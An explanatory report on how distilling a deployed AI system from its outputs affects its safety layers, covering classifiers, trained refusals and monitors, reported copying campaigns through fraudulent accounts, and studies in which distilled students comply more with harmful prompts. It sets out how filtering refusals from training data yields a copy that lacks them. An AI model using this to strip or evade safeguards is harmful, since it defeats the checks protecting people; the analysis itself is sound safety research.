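# Which safety layers are lost when a deployed AI system is copied from its outputs

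## What is a copy made from outputs, and what protects the original?

A deployed AI system is a language model together with the protections its developer has put around it. When someone types a question into a commercial chatbot, the question and the answer both pass through several checks, some inside the model and some in separate programs. Another developer can collect these answers in bulk and train a new model to imitate them, without access to the first model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. In this report, the *original* is the deployed system, including all its protections, and the *copy*, or behavioural clone, is the new model trained on its answers.

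The technique is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In an experiment the imitated model is the teacher and the imitator is the student. Take a harmless pair. The prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" and the teacher's recorded answer is "Because yeast gives off gas." The student's developer feeds in the prompt and checks how probable the student makes each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the recorded answer. If the student gives "Because" a probability of 0.2, the penalty for that token is −ln 0.2, about 1.6. Training nudges the student's weights so that the probability rises, and at 0.8 the penalty has fallen to about 0.2. Over the whole answer, the quantity to reduce is

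L = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the recorded answer, and p is the probability the student gives it. After enough pairs the student answers new prompts more and more as the teacher would. Nothing about the teacher enters the sum except the text it produced. That text may include written reasoning as well as a final answer, and reasoning is what many copiers want most.

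The student's developer has usually trained it on a lot of other text before the copying, and may train it further afterwards. A copy can therefore have habits, such as refusals, that it didn't get from the original.

Distillation is also an ordinary tool. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates authorised distillation, inside a company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, where the copier often has only the outputs. A developer working in-house can train the student on the teacher's internal activations or its full spread of probabilities. For the bread answer, the student might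 learn that the teacher put 0.6 on "Because", 0.2 on "Yeast" and a little on everything else, while an outsider would see only the word "Because". The in-house developer can also repeat its safety training on the small model and run it behind the same checks as the large one.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and doesn't need to train anything. They also get whatever safety training put into the weights, but not the programs that ran beside the model on the developer's servers. Someone who copies the model from its outputs gets neither the weights nor those programs.

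Permission does not affect which safety layers are lost in copying. Someone licensed to train only on a system's outputs has the same material to work with as someone who collected them through accounts opened under false names.

### One harmful request, six layers

Suppose someone asks a hosted chatbot for help breaking into a company's computers. Six protections may keep them from getting it. Developers arrange these protections differently, and some leave several out, so the order here is only typical.

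In the *account check*, the developer assesses the user rather than the request, using details such as payment information, location and earlier bans. Anthropic, for example, does not sell access to Claude in China. When its systems detect signs of abuse, they can require proof of identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that don't provide it, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

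If the account is in order, the user's request follows the *system prompt*, the deployer's standing instructions. The model receives both as one text, so an instruction to decline help with intrusions influences the answer the same way any other text in the input does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chatbot improved the handling of harmful requests, in single messages and in longer conversations.

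An *input classifier* is a separate model, or a small probe attached to the main one, that checks the request and can block it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. A flagged request about hacking went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused outright, and the user was notified. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers caught some harmless requests because it had tuned them to be cautious.

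If a harmful request gets as far as the main model, the model may decline it because of a *trained refusal*, which is a disposition to decline such requests that training has put into the model's weights. No outside program is involved. The model generates "I can't help with that" the same way it generates a recipe or a poem, because training has made those words likely after such a request.

The *output classifier* checks the model's answer and can block it, in some systems before the model has finished writing it. Developers add one because a request that looks innocent can still lead to a dangerous answer.

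The last layer is the *monitor*, a process that reviews use over time and can lead to warnings, bans or repairs to the other layers. It is the only one of the six that can catch a pattern spread over many requests when each looks harmless alone. It needs records, which is why Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of all traffic for Fable 5 and models of similar capability. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the same period is the default for the current model.

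### Inside the weights and outside them

Of those six layers, only the trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, which makes it a *model-level safeguard*. The other five are *system-level safeguards*, which run outside the weights.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses the terms "system-level" and "model-level" safeguards without formally defining them, but its tests make the meaning clear. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. CAISI measured the capabilities of the American comparison models with their system-level safeguards off and their model-level safeguards on. It tested their safeguards on the public versions, which had system-level safeguards on, including any domain-specific classifiers the developer had configured. CAISI added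 no system-level safeguards to GLM-5.2 or the other Chinese models in the safeguard tests, because people who host a downloaded model have none unless they build them. CAISI adds that methods exist for removing refusals from open-weight models, so the host can remove the model-level safeguards too.

The system prompt belongs on the system side because it sits outside the weights and anyone who runs the model can change or delete it. The classification is not clear-cut, since the prompt is text rather than a program and CAISI lists it with the settings for running GLM-5.2, not with the safeguards.

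Anthropic's current top models show how much the system side can matter. Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls the two "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the technical documentation and finds that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. Anthropic is more exact about the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describing two configurations "sharing identical model weights".

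Fable and Mythos perform alike on tasks that seldom trigger the safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. They differ widely on hacking. The first Fable made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when Anthropic tested it with the classifiers set to block outright, while the company was advertising Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. The test included no attempts to evade the classifiers, so it measures how much the classifiers cover, not how hard they are to evade. Since the two models had the same weights, the whole gap came from outside the weights.

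Mythos still has safeguards. Anthropic vets its users and retains their traffic, and the model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic keeps for testing have neither kind of safeguard. A copy of Fable differs from all of these models because someone else trained its weights and it runs on someone else's servers. Its protection has to come from its new developer or from whatever it learned from the training text.

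### How much copying companies report

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report gave much larger numbers, with the largest for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before late February 2026 | over 150,000 | Anthropic, February |
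| Moonshot AI | before late February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | before late February 2026 | over 13 million | Anthropic, February |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | Anthropic, September |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | Anthropic, September |
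| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | Anthropic, September |

Alibaba's total averages roughly 1.6 million exchanges a day, and Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million. The periods differ too much for a ranking, and some of the growth since February may come from better detection.

The figures also count traffic rather than training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude, showed them the replies, and saved at least some of these for training. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal tools for developing models. So fewer prompt-and-answer pairs ended up in a student's training data than the table suggests, though how many fewer is unknown. The remainder may still be plenty, because Anthropic found in its own research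 that distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools) from fewer exchanges than these campaigns gathered.

Anthropic has an interest in these accusations because it competes with the companies it names, and its February post also argues for export controls on advanced chips. It attributes the campaigns with "high confidence", but attributions of this kind are disputed. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a similar accusation in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and reports that they have extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. It is hard to judge how far this independently confirms Anthropic's claims, since Anthropic shares technical indicators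 with the authorities.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory lists twelve models that DeepSeek drew on, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. A student model with twelve teachers is not strictly a copy of any of them. Laboratory experiments can come close to having a single teacher and a single student, but models on the market are likely to be blends.

### The claim about safeguards

These companies have reason to object both because they lose business and because a copy may have the original's abilities without its protections. In February, Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. The same day, the Frontier Model Forum wrote in a discussion of coding ability that distilled models learn "little, if any," of their source's safety training. By September, Anthropic had dropped its qualification and wrote that Claude's safeguards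 "do not transfer when our models are distilled by an unauthorized lab."

That last sentence, about safeguards, is the claim to test. Anthropic gives no measurement to support it. For the related point about abilities, Anthropic cites research that found a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. The word "safeguards" also covers all six layers. The claim is true almost by definition for a classifier on Anthropic's servers, because the copy runs somewhere else. But it could be false for a trained refusal, because a refusal is an output, and a student can learn from any output in its training data.

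## Which safety layers leave a trace in the outputs?

A copy can learn to refuse because a refusal is text that someone can record. Any other protection can reach the copy only by changing the text in the training data. Much of what a copy can inherit therefore depends on how the layers fit together, and some notation helps keep track of them.

### The original as a series of steps

Let x be the user's request and s the system prompt. The input classifier either passes the request, I(x) = 1, or blocks it, I(x) = 0. The model then takes s and x together and writes a draft d, with probability M(d | s, x). The output classifier passes the draft, O(x, d) = 1, or blocks it, O(x, d) = 0. The user receives

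y = d if I(x) = 1 and O(x, d) = 1, and y = a block otherwise.

Trained refusals have no separate symbol in the formula because they are part of M. The formula omits the account check and the monitor because they mostly affect whether a user can send x.

When a classifier blocks a request at the start, the response has no content, only a refusal flag and usually a label such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*. If the classifier stops an answer partway, the guide tells developers to discard the fragment. Developers can also have another Claude model answer instead. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that this switch is on by default in Anthropic's own apps. Blocked biology requests, for example, go to Claude Opus 5, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model.

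### What enters the training data

Someone making a copy sends requests to the original, records what comes back and throws some of the records away. Training then adjusts the student's weights, θ, to reduce

L(θ) = −Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

where the sum runs over the records that the copier kept. Each term is the penalty for one whole answer, the same quantity that the bread example broke down token by token. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, used this objective to copy a medical language model. They assumed that a copier has only the final text, after any moderation.

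This sum does not include the system prompt or the classifiers. It also has no term for a request that nobody sent or a record that the copier deleted, so what the student would say in those cases does not affect the penalty.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that minimising this kind of loss makes the learner reproduce the expert's recorded frequencies for requests that the data covers. If nine in ten recorded answers to a request are refusals, the ideal learner refuses it nine times in ten. The result assumes a finite list of situations, so it holds only approximately for a language model.

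The recorded frequencies can differ from the model's own, because the output classifier has already removed some drafts. Among the answers that get through, a text y appears with probability

q(y | x) = M(y | s, x) · O(x, y) / C(x)

where C(x) is the chance that a draft passes the output classifier. The ideal student ends up imitating q, which describes the model after filtering.

### Three possible fates

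A layer is *copied as behaviour* if it changes the wording of answers that the copier keeps. The trained refusal is the obvious case, but the system prompt can be copied this way too. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot is instructed to suggest seeing a doctor whenever a customer describes chest pain. The recorded answers contain the suggestion but not the instruction, so a student model trained on them learns to make the suggestion without being instructed to. This happens only if the pharmacy's prompt was in place when the copier collected the answers. Developers who reach a model through its API, the connection that programs use, usually write their own system prompt, so the instructions in the model company's chatbot don't affect the answers they record.

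A classifier usually leaves a gap in the outputs. When it blocks a request or a draft, the copier gets nothing worth training on, so the student learns neither to refuse the request nor to answer it. The gap also keeps the dangerous answer out of the data, but that may protect less than it seems to, given the research Anthropic cites on dangerous abilities in distilled models. If a weaker model answers the blocked request, its text fills the gap, including any refusals it writes.

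The account check and the monitor normally leave no trace in the data, because they change a user's access and not the answers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily revoke access to its cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and further requests then return an error code. A copier who loses access this way has fewer records, but the ones already collected are unchanged.

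Monitoring can affect answers in some systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training that lets the company make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A copier with a flagged account would collect more refusals than an ordinary user. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, to make the data less valuable. In both cases monitoring would change the student's training text, but the student would learn only the altered answers and would have no process for reviewing its own users.

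Monitoring also leads to repairs. If the original's developer discovers that the model answers some harmful request and retrains it to refuse, answers collected before the repair still show the old behaviour. A copy trained on those answers inherits the flaw and keeps it unless its own developer fixes it.

### Refusals from the weights and from a classifier

Two chatbots could respond to every request for help with a break-in by saying "I can't help with that," but for different reasons. In one, the model writes the sentence because of its training. In the other, the model would have given instructions, but a classifier replaces them with the same sentence. The two sets of records are identical, so for any given setting of the student's weights, the loss L(θ) is the same on both sets. Training on either set therefore produces the same student, apart from the randomness of training.

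This means a protection outside the teacher's weights can end up inside the student's. A student trained on the second chatbot's outputs could learn to refuse even though the chatbot's own weights contained no such refusal.

The copier, unlike the student, can often tell the cases apart. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, another developer guide, the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, classifier stops carry a special flag, and requests that fail validation return an error. Research software can save this information automatically. Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, records classifier declines and which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. These labels are stored alongside the text, but the loss is calculated only on the text, so they affect the student only if the copier uses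 them to decide what to keep or writes them into the training text.

With Anthropic's current format, a copy is unlikely to learn to refuse from a classifier stop, because an empty response is useless as an example of a good answer and most copiers would presumably drop it. The copy is much more likely to learn the refusal if a service shows it as an ordinary sentence.

### A million exchanges

Suppose a copier records 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 contain harmful requests. The model refuses 900 of these requests, an output classifier blocks 80 harmful drafts, and 20 harmful answers get through. The original system answers all the harmless requests. These numbers are invented, and the share of harmful requests in real campaigns may be very different.

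The copy's training data depends on what the copier does next:

| What the copier keeps | Usable records | Refusals | Harmful answers | Refusals as a share of recorded responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with classifier stops shown as refusal sentences | 1,000,000 | 980 | 20 | 98% |
| Answers and the model's refusals, without classifier stops | 999,920 | 900 | 20 | 97.8% |
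| Answers only | 999,020 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

If the copier keeps the model's refusals, they make up about 0.09% of the usable data, but a smaller share of the training tokens because refusals are short. If a refusal has 50 tokens and an ordinary answer 1,000, refusals supply only about 0.0045% of the tokens. Some developers correct for length. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of copying agents that operate websites, divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, which would bring refusals back to 0.09% of the total weight.

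A small share is not necessarily a problem, because the student learns what to say given a particular request, and 999,000 answers about bread, spreadsheets and the like do not contradict a refusal to help with a break-in. The 900 examples do need to be enough for the student to recognise the kinds of request that call for a refusal, and we can't tell from the formula whether they are.

In the middle row, the model alone refuses 90% of the harmful requests. The classifier removes most of the harmful drafts, so refusals make up 900 of the 920 responses that remain, or 97.8%. An ideal student trained on these responses would therefore refuse more often than the model it imitates. This depends on the 80 blocked requests resembling the 900 refused ones. If all 80 concerned one branch of biology and the model refused nothing in that branch, the classifier would simply leave a gap in the data,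 with no refusals on that subject.

In the last row, the copier has deleted the refusals as useless. A refusal teaches nothing about coding or mathematics, and some refusals are responses to harmless requests that customers would want the copy to answer. Researchers also delete refusals. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026), a study of how hidden triggers pass from teacher to student, removes all of them before training to compare distillation methods fairly. In the invented example, the deletion leaves 20 harmful answers and no refusals. Twenty answers in a million may have little effect, but every remaining response to a harmful request now complies with it. The copier produced this result just by cleaning the data, without attacking the original's safeguards.

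Many copiers may have no refusals to delete from their training data. According to the Frontier Model Forum, copiers usually want mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, image interpretation, and general reasoning. The American agencies' account of DeepSeek's campaigns adds legal work and creative writing. Few questions in these areas call for a refusal, though requests about code can touch on hacking. Jahan and Sun took their 48,000 prompts from public collections of medical questions and trained on 25,000 of the answers, none of which were refusals. Moonshot's data may include refusals, because Anthropic reported that Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, and some customers presumably asked for harmful things.

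### Where the examples run thin

Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning that trains a program to repeat recorded actions. Its best-known weakness is that the program learns little about situations the recordings rarely cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, tested their methods on a racing game. A good driver stays near the middle of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from the edge. When a program trained on them makes a small mistake, it drifts towards the edge, where it makes more mistakes because the recordings barely cover what it sees there.

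Suppose the learner errs with probability ε in situations the expert would have met, a task has T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The learner's expected total loss is then at most T²ε above the expert's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth.

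Rajaraman and colleagues give an informal derivation. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the learner never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and summing over all steps gives the expected number of lost steps, roughly εT²/2 for small ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sum is about 4.9, compared with 0.1 if the learner could recover at once from every error.

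The original system normally refuses a harmful request straight away, so its recorded conversations contain hardly any cases in which the assistant gives half of a harmful answer and then stops. If the copy wrongly starts to answer the first message, it has to continue from its own partial answer, and the data contains few examples of how to return to refusing. The copy might therefore refuse single questions nearly as well as the original but do much worse in long conversations or multi-step tasks.

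The quadratic figure is a worst case. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats language model training as behavioural cloning and cites a proof that the loss used here can avoid error amplification entirely, provided the student can represent the teacher exactly. A small student of a very large model probably can't, in which case errors can build up again.

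Ross and colleagues also developed a remedy in which they let the learner act, ask the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and add those answers to the training data. Someone copying a chatbot could likewise ask it how it would continue the student's half-finished answers. To repair the refusals, though, they would have to send harmful conversations on purpose and keep the refusals that came back. A copier who wants coding ability has little reason to do that.

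Some kinds of harmful request may be missing from the data altogether. If one kind makes up a millionth of the requests a copier sends, the chance that it never appears is about 37% in a million exchanges and about 90% in 100,000. Defences against copying can therefore reduce the number of refusals in the data, along with everything else. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. A cut of that size, spread evenly across the invented data, would leave between 9 and 90 of the 900 refusals. The copy would also have much less material for learning the original's abilities.

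Rajaraman and colleagues describe their learner as forced to act arbitrarily in situations the data doesn't cover, because it starts with no knowledge. A language model's answers in those situations depend instead on its earlier training and on how the copying has changed it. A student that already refused harmful requests might go on refusing them. But training on harmless questions can change how it responds to harmful ones, because all its answers depend on the same weights. Jahan and Sun's student was less safe after the copying than before. Harmless answers might also carry traits of the teacher that no one can spot in the text, a possibility that *Imprinting* (2026) examines with data that includes no harmful requests or refusals.

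### What the mechanism predicts

The predictions below assume that the copier trains on the text of the answers alone and adds no protections afterwards.

| Layer | What it leaves in the records | Predicted fate | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Nothing in the answers | Absent | Nothing in the training text; the copy's host would have to build a new check |
| System prompt | Answers that follow its instructions | Copied in part, as behaviour | The prompt was not in use during collection, or the copier asked nothing that it affects |
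| Input classifier | Missing answers | Gap | The block appears as a refusal sentence, or another model answers |
| Trained refusal | Refusal text | Copied as behaviour if the copier asks harmful questions and keeps the refusals; otherwise not learned from the original | The student already had refusals of its own, or copying weakens them |
| Output classifier | Missing answers, and a higher share of refusals among those that remain | Gap, though it may make a copied refusal stricter | The block appears as a refusal sentence, or the blocked requests differ from those the model refuses |
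| Monitor | Usually nothing in the answers | Absent | The developer alters answers for flagged users |

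## Do trained refusals survive the copying?

If the mechanism is right, a copy learns to refuse from the original only when its training data contains refusals. Experiments on this need careful interpretation because a copy may answer harmful requests for several reasons. Its data may have contained no refusals. The student may have refused before copying, and further training may have weakened that habit, as it might have with any teacher or none. Or the student may never have refused much, and copying only made it better at answering questions, including harmful ones. A copier can fix the first problem by collecting different data, but the other two depend on the student they started with.

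### A medical model copied from harmless answers

Jahan and Sun trained their medical copy on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. The copy was built on LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used LoRA, which lowers the cost of training by leaving a model's existing weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. The training took 16 hours on one graphics processor, and they put the cost at about $12.

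They then wrote 50 harmful medical prompts in ten categories and gave them to the teacher, the student and LLaMA-3 before the copying. A separate model, LLaMA Guard, labelled each response safe or unsafe. For a larger test, they had another language model reword each prompt in a harmful set about 100 times, and used 5,000 of the results.

| Measure | LLaMA-3 before copying | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
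| Unsafe responses, 50 handwritten prompts | 46% | 66% | 86% |
| Unsafe responses, 5,000 generated prompts | 48% | 49% | 65% |
| Gave a substantive answer, 50 handwritten prompts | 78% | 14% | 94% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that the teacher's skill passed to the student and its safety did not.

The small number of handwritten prompts matters less because the results on them are so one-sided. The student gave 43 unsafe responses and the teacher 33, and the paper reports that their labels differed on exactly ten prompts, so the student was the unsafe one on all ten. If the two models were equally safe, a split that lopsided would turn up about once in 500 tests. Where the student and the untuned LLaMA-3 differed, the student was the unsafe one on 21 prompts and LLaMA-3 on one. The student also did worse on the 5,000 generated prompts, but these add less evidence than 5,000 independent prompts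 would, because they are rewordings of a much smaller set.

It is unclear what safe behavior the student could have learned from the teacher, because LLaMA Guard flagged 33 of the teacher's 50 responses to the handwritten prompts as unsafe. Yet the teacher gave a substantive answer to only seven of those prompts, so at least 26 of the flagged responses did not count as answers. These figures are hard to reconcile, and at least one of them probably doesn't measure what its name suggests.

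The untuned LLaMA-3 is also an awkward baseline. Jahan and Sun call it a "base model", which usually means a model not trained to follow instructions or to refuse, though they do not say so explicitly. It tried to answer 78% of the harmful prompts before any copying, so it had few refusals to lose. Its unsafe rate of 46% may be lower partly because its answers were muddled rather than careful. If so, much of the rise to 86% comes from the model learning to answer medical questions properly.

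The student also did not come to resemble its teacher very closely. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts token by token, the student's answers to harmless questions scored 0.42 against the teacher's, while the untuned model's scored 0.50. The student did slightly better on the cosine similarity of whole sentences, scoring 0.35 to the untuned model's 0.32. The paper's discussion gives the student's BERTScore against the teacher as 0.54, but the results table lists that number as the score between the student and the untuned LLaMA-3.

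Jahan and Sun also varied the amount of training data. Students trained on 5,000 answers gave unsafe responses to 76% of the handwritten prompts, and those trained on 10,000 did so for 86%, a difference of only five prompts. Training on 1,000 harmless answers, all from one collection of research questions, was enough to raise the rate to 68%, from 46% for the untuned model.

This is good evidence that a student trained without refusals does not learn to refuse from the teacher's other answers. It is weaker evidence that copying destroys safety, because neither model had much safety to lose. The study also did not train a student on human answers to the same questions, which would have shown how much of the change came from the teacher.

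### Students that already refused

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used teacher and student models that had already received safety training from their developers, so the students had refusals that copying could remove. The models came from three open-weight families, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen. In each family, a model with 7 to 9 billion weights taught one with 2 or 3 billion. The training data was about 11,400 harmless instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn.

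Their method gave the student more than text. The quantity to reduce was

L = ½ L_text + ½ L_teacher

where L_text is the usual penalty on the dataset's reference answers, and L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For a single token,

L_teacher = Σᵥ p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Outside copiers usually lack these probabilities, so the experiment is closer to a company distilling its own model. What it tests is whether distillation on harmless data disturbs refusals that are already there.

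Budathoki and colleagues trained some students with a *chat template*, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and others on plain text. They then tested all the students with the template, as a deployed chatbot would run. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each student complied with, which is how often its trained refusals failed.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
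|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| LLaMA, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

With the chat template, all three students became less safe on both tests. On plain text they barely changed, apart from LLaMA's jump to 30% on HarmBench. That jump looks like an outlier, because LLaMA scored 11% when only the teacher's inputs had the template, and about 12.5% under two other ways of measuring the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. LLaMA's 40% with the template is also less solid, since it drops to about 26% under those two measures, but that is still double the starting rate.

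The training appears to have changed the students' internals as well as their style. Budathoki and colleagues estimated the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. After training with the chat template, the new direction's cosine similarity to the original was between 0.53 and 0.75, where 1 means no change. After training on plain text, it was at least 0.97. In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, adding the original direction back into the plain-text students reduced their compliance, to zero in two of the three families.

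They argue that refusals are tied to the markers of a chat, and that training on thousands of harmless chats weakens this link. They attribute the effect mainly to the template in the student's inputs, but their results support this less clearly. In the two model families where they tested it, compliance stayed within about two percentage points of its starting level when only the teacher or only the student used the template. The large increases came when both used it.

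The teacher may also explain part of the student's 51% compliance. One of the paper's tables describes the teachers as fine-tuned, or trained further, and the paper reports elsewhere that fine-tuning with the chat template raised the Gemma teacher's compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12% to 46%. If Budathoki and colleagues distilled from that version, the student learned from a teacher that already refused much less often.

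The students that kept their refusals had also learned less. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template, but only to 23.6 on plain text. Budathoki and colleagues doubt that weaker learning explains the better safety, but their main counterexample is LLaMA's 30% figure, which is doubtful.

### Copying, or just more training?

Researchers knew about this kind of erosion before they studied it in distillation. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported it in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Plawan Kumar Rath, 2026) reviews the work that followed, citing a study in which a few hundred selected harmless examples were enough to weaken refusals. In a 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training is often only "a few tokens deep", so a refusal depends on the first few words of the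 response.

Training on harmless questions could easily weaken a model's refusals by accident. Suppose a model refuses by starting with "I can't", and its developer then trains it on thousands of answers that go straight to the point. The model becomes more likely to start that way after any question, including a harmful one, and the loss L(θ) doesn't penalize this because the data contains only harmless questions.

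Training a student model on another model's text alone is enough to make it respond safely less often. In *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three small students on a GPT model's worked solutions to reasoning problems and tested them on 80 harmful prompts. The share of safe responses fell from 55% to 16% for the Qwen student, from 48% to 28% for the Llama student and from 71% to 45% for the BLOOM student. The Qwen student's score on the reasoning problems rose from 17% to 65%.

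We should be cautious about calling BLOOM's responses "safe". Before training, BLOOM solved about 3% of the reasoning problems, so many of its safe responses were probably too confused to help anyone. Budathoki and colleagues found the same effect. After one of their interventions, nine of a LLaMA student's 40 outputs became repetitive or wandered off topic. The student's measured compliance fell, but the judge had counted incoherent text as a failure to comply.

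Ma and colleagues also tried to limit the damage, on the theory that a model stays safe as long as its weights stay near their starting point. After each pass through the data they measured how far the weights had moved, Δ = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖. If Δ exceeded a limit τ, they shortened the step:

θ = θ_old + (τ/Δ)(θ_new − θ_old)

They combined this with a second change, which left out the reasoning tokens the student could already predict best. With both changes, 69% of the Qwen student's responses were safe, compared with 16% for the ordinary student. It scored 36% instead of 65% on the type of problem it had trained on, but did slightly better on average than the ordinary student on other reasoning tests. The result fits the erosion account, since refusals survived when the weights moved less, but the experiment with both changes can't show which one preserved the refusals.

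Rath's experiment separates the effect of copying a teacher from the effect of training on other text, which the evidence above does not. It tests a different kind of refusal. Each question describes two people and asks which of them fits some description, but gives no basis for choosing, so the right response is to decline to guess. Rath trained one set of students on a teacher's answers to 51,760 everyday prompts and another on human-written answers to the same prompts.

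Google's Gemma-2-2B declined 77% of these questions before any further training. Training on the human-written answers turned 6 to 10% of its refusals into guesses, depending on the run, and training on the teacher's answers turned 10 to 15%. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the figures were 3% and 7%, from a single run each. Very roughly, half of the loss in these two models came from further training of any kind and the rest from the teacher's text. The two other models Rath tested declined much less often before training, and their answers varied so much between runs that little can be concluded from the comparison.

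Refusals of harmful requests, such as help with a break-in, may be harder or easier to remove than refusals to guess about a stranger. But the result suggests that someone copying a system could lose some of the student model's refusals even if the original contributed nothing to the loss.

### Distilled reasoning models

Models that learn from a teacher's written reasoning can become much less safe. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from stronger reasoning teachers with ordinary chat versions of the same models. On HADES, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%.

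*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found a much smaller change. It compared six models that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the models they started from. Accuracy at identifying risky content in Chinese fell from 76.2% in the original models to 74.0% in the students. The two results are compatible, because a student may still recognise harmful material without refusing to produce it.

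R1 was also a less safe model to copy than users of DeepSeek's own service might have guessed. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), puts R1's unsafe rate at over 20% by itself and around 10% with an external "risk control system". A student model trained on R1's unfiltered answers would be imitating R1 without that system, at the higher unsafe rate.

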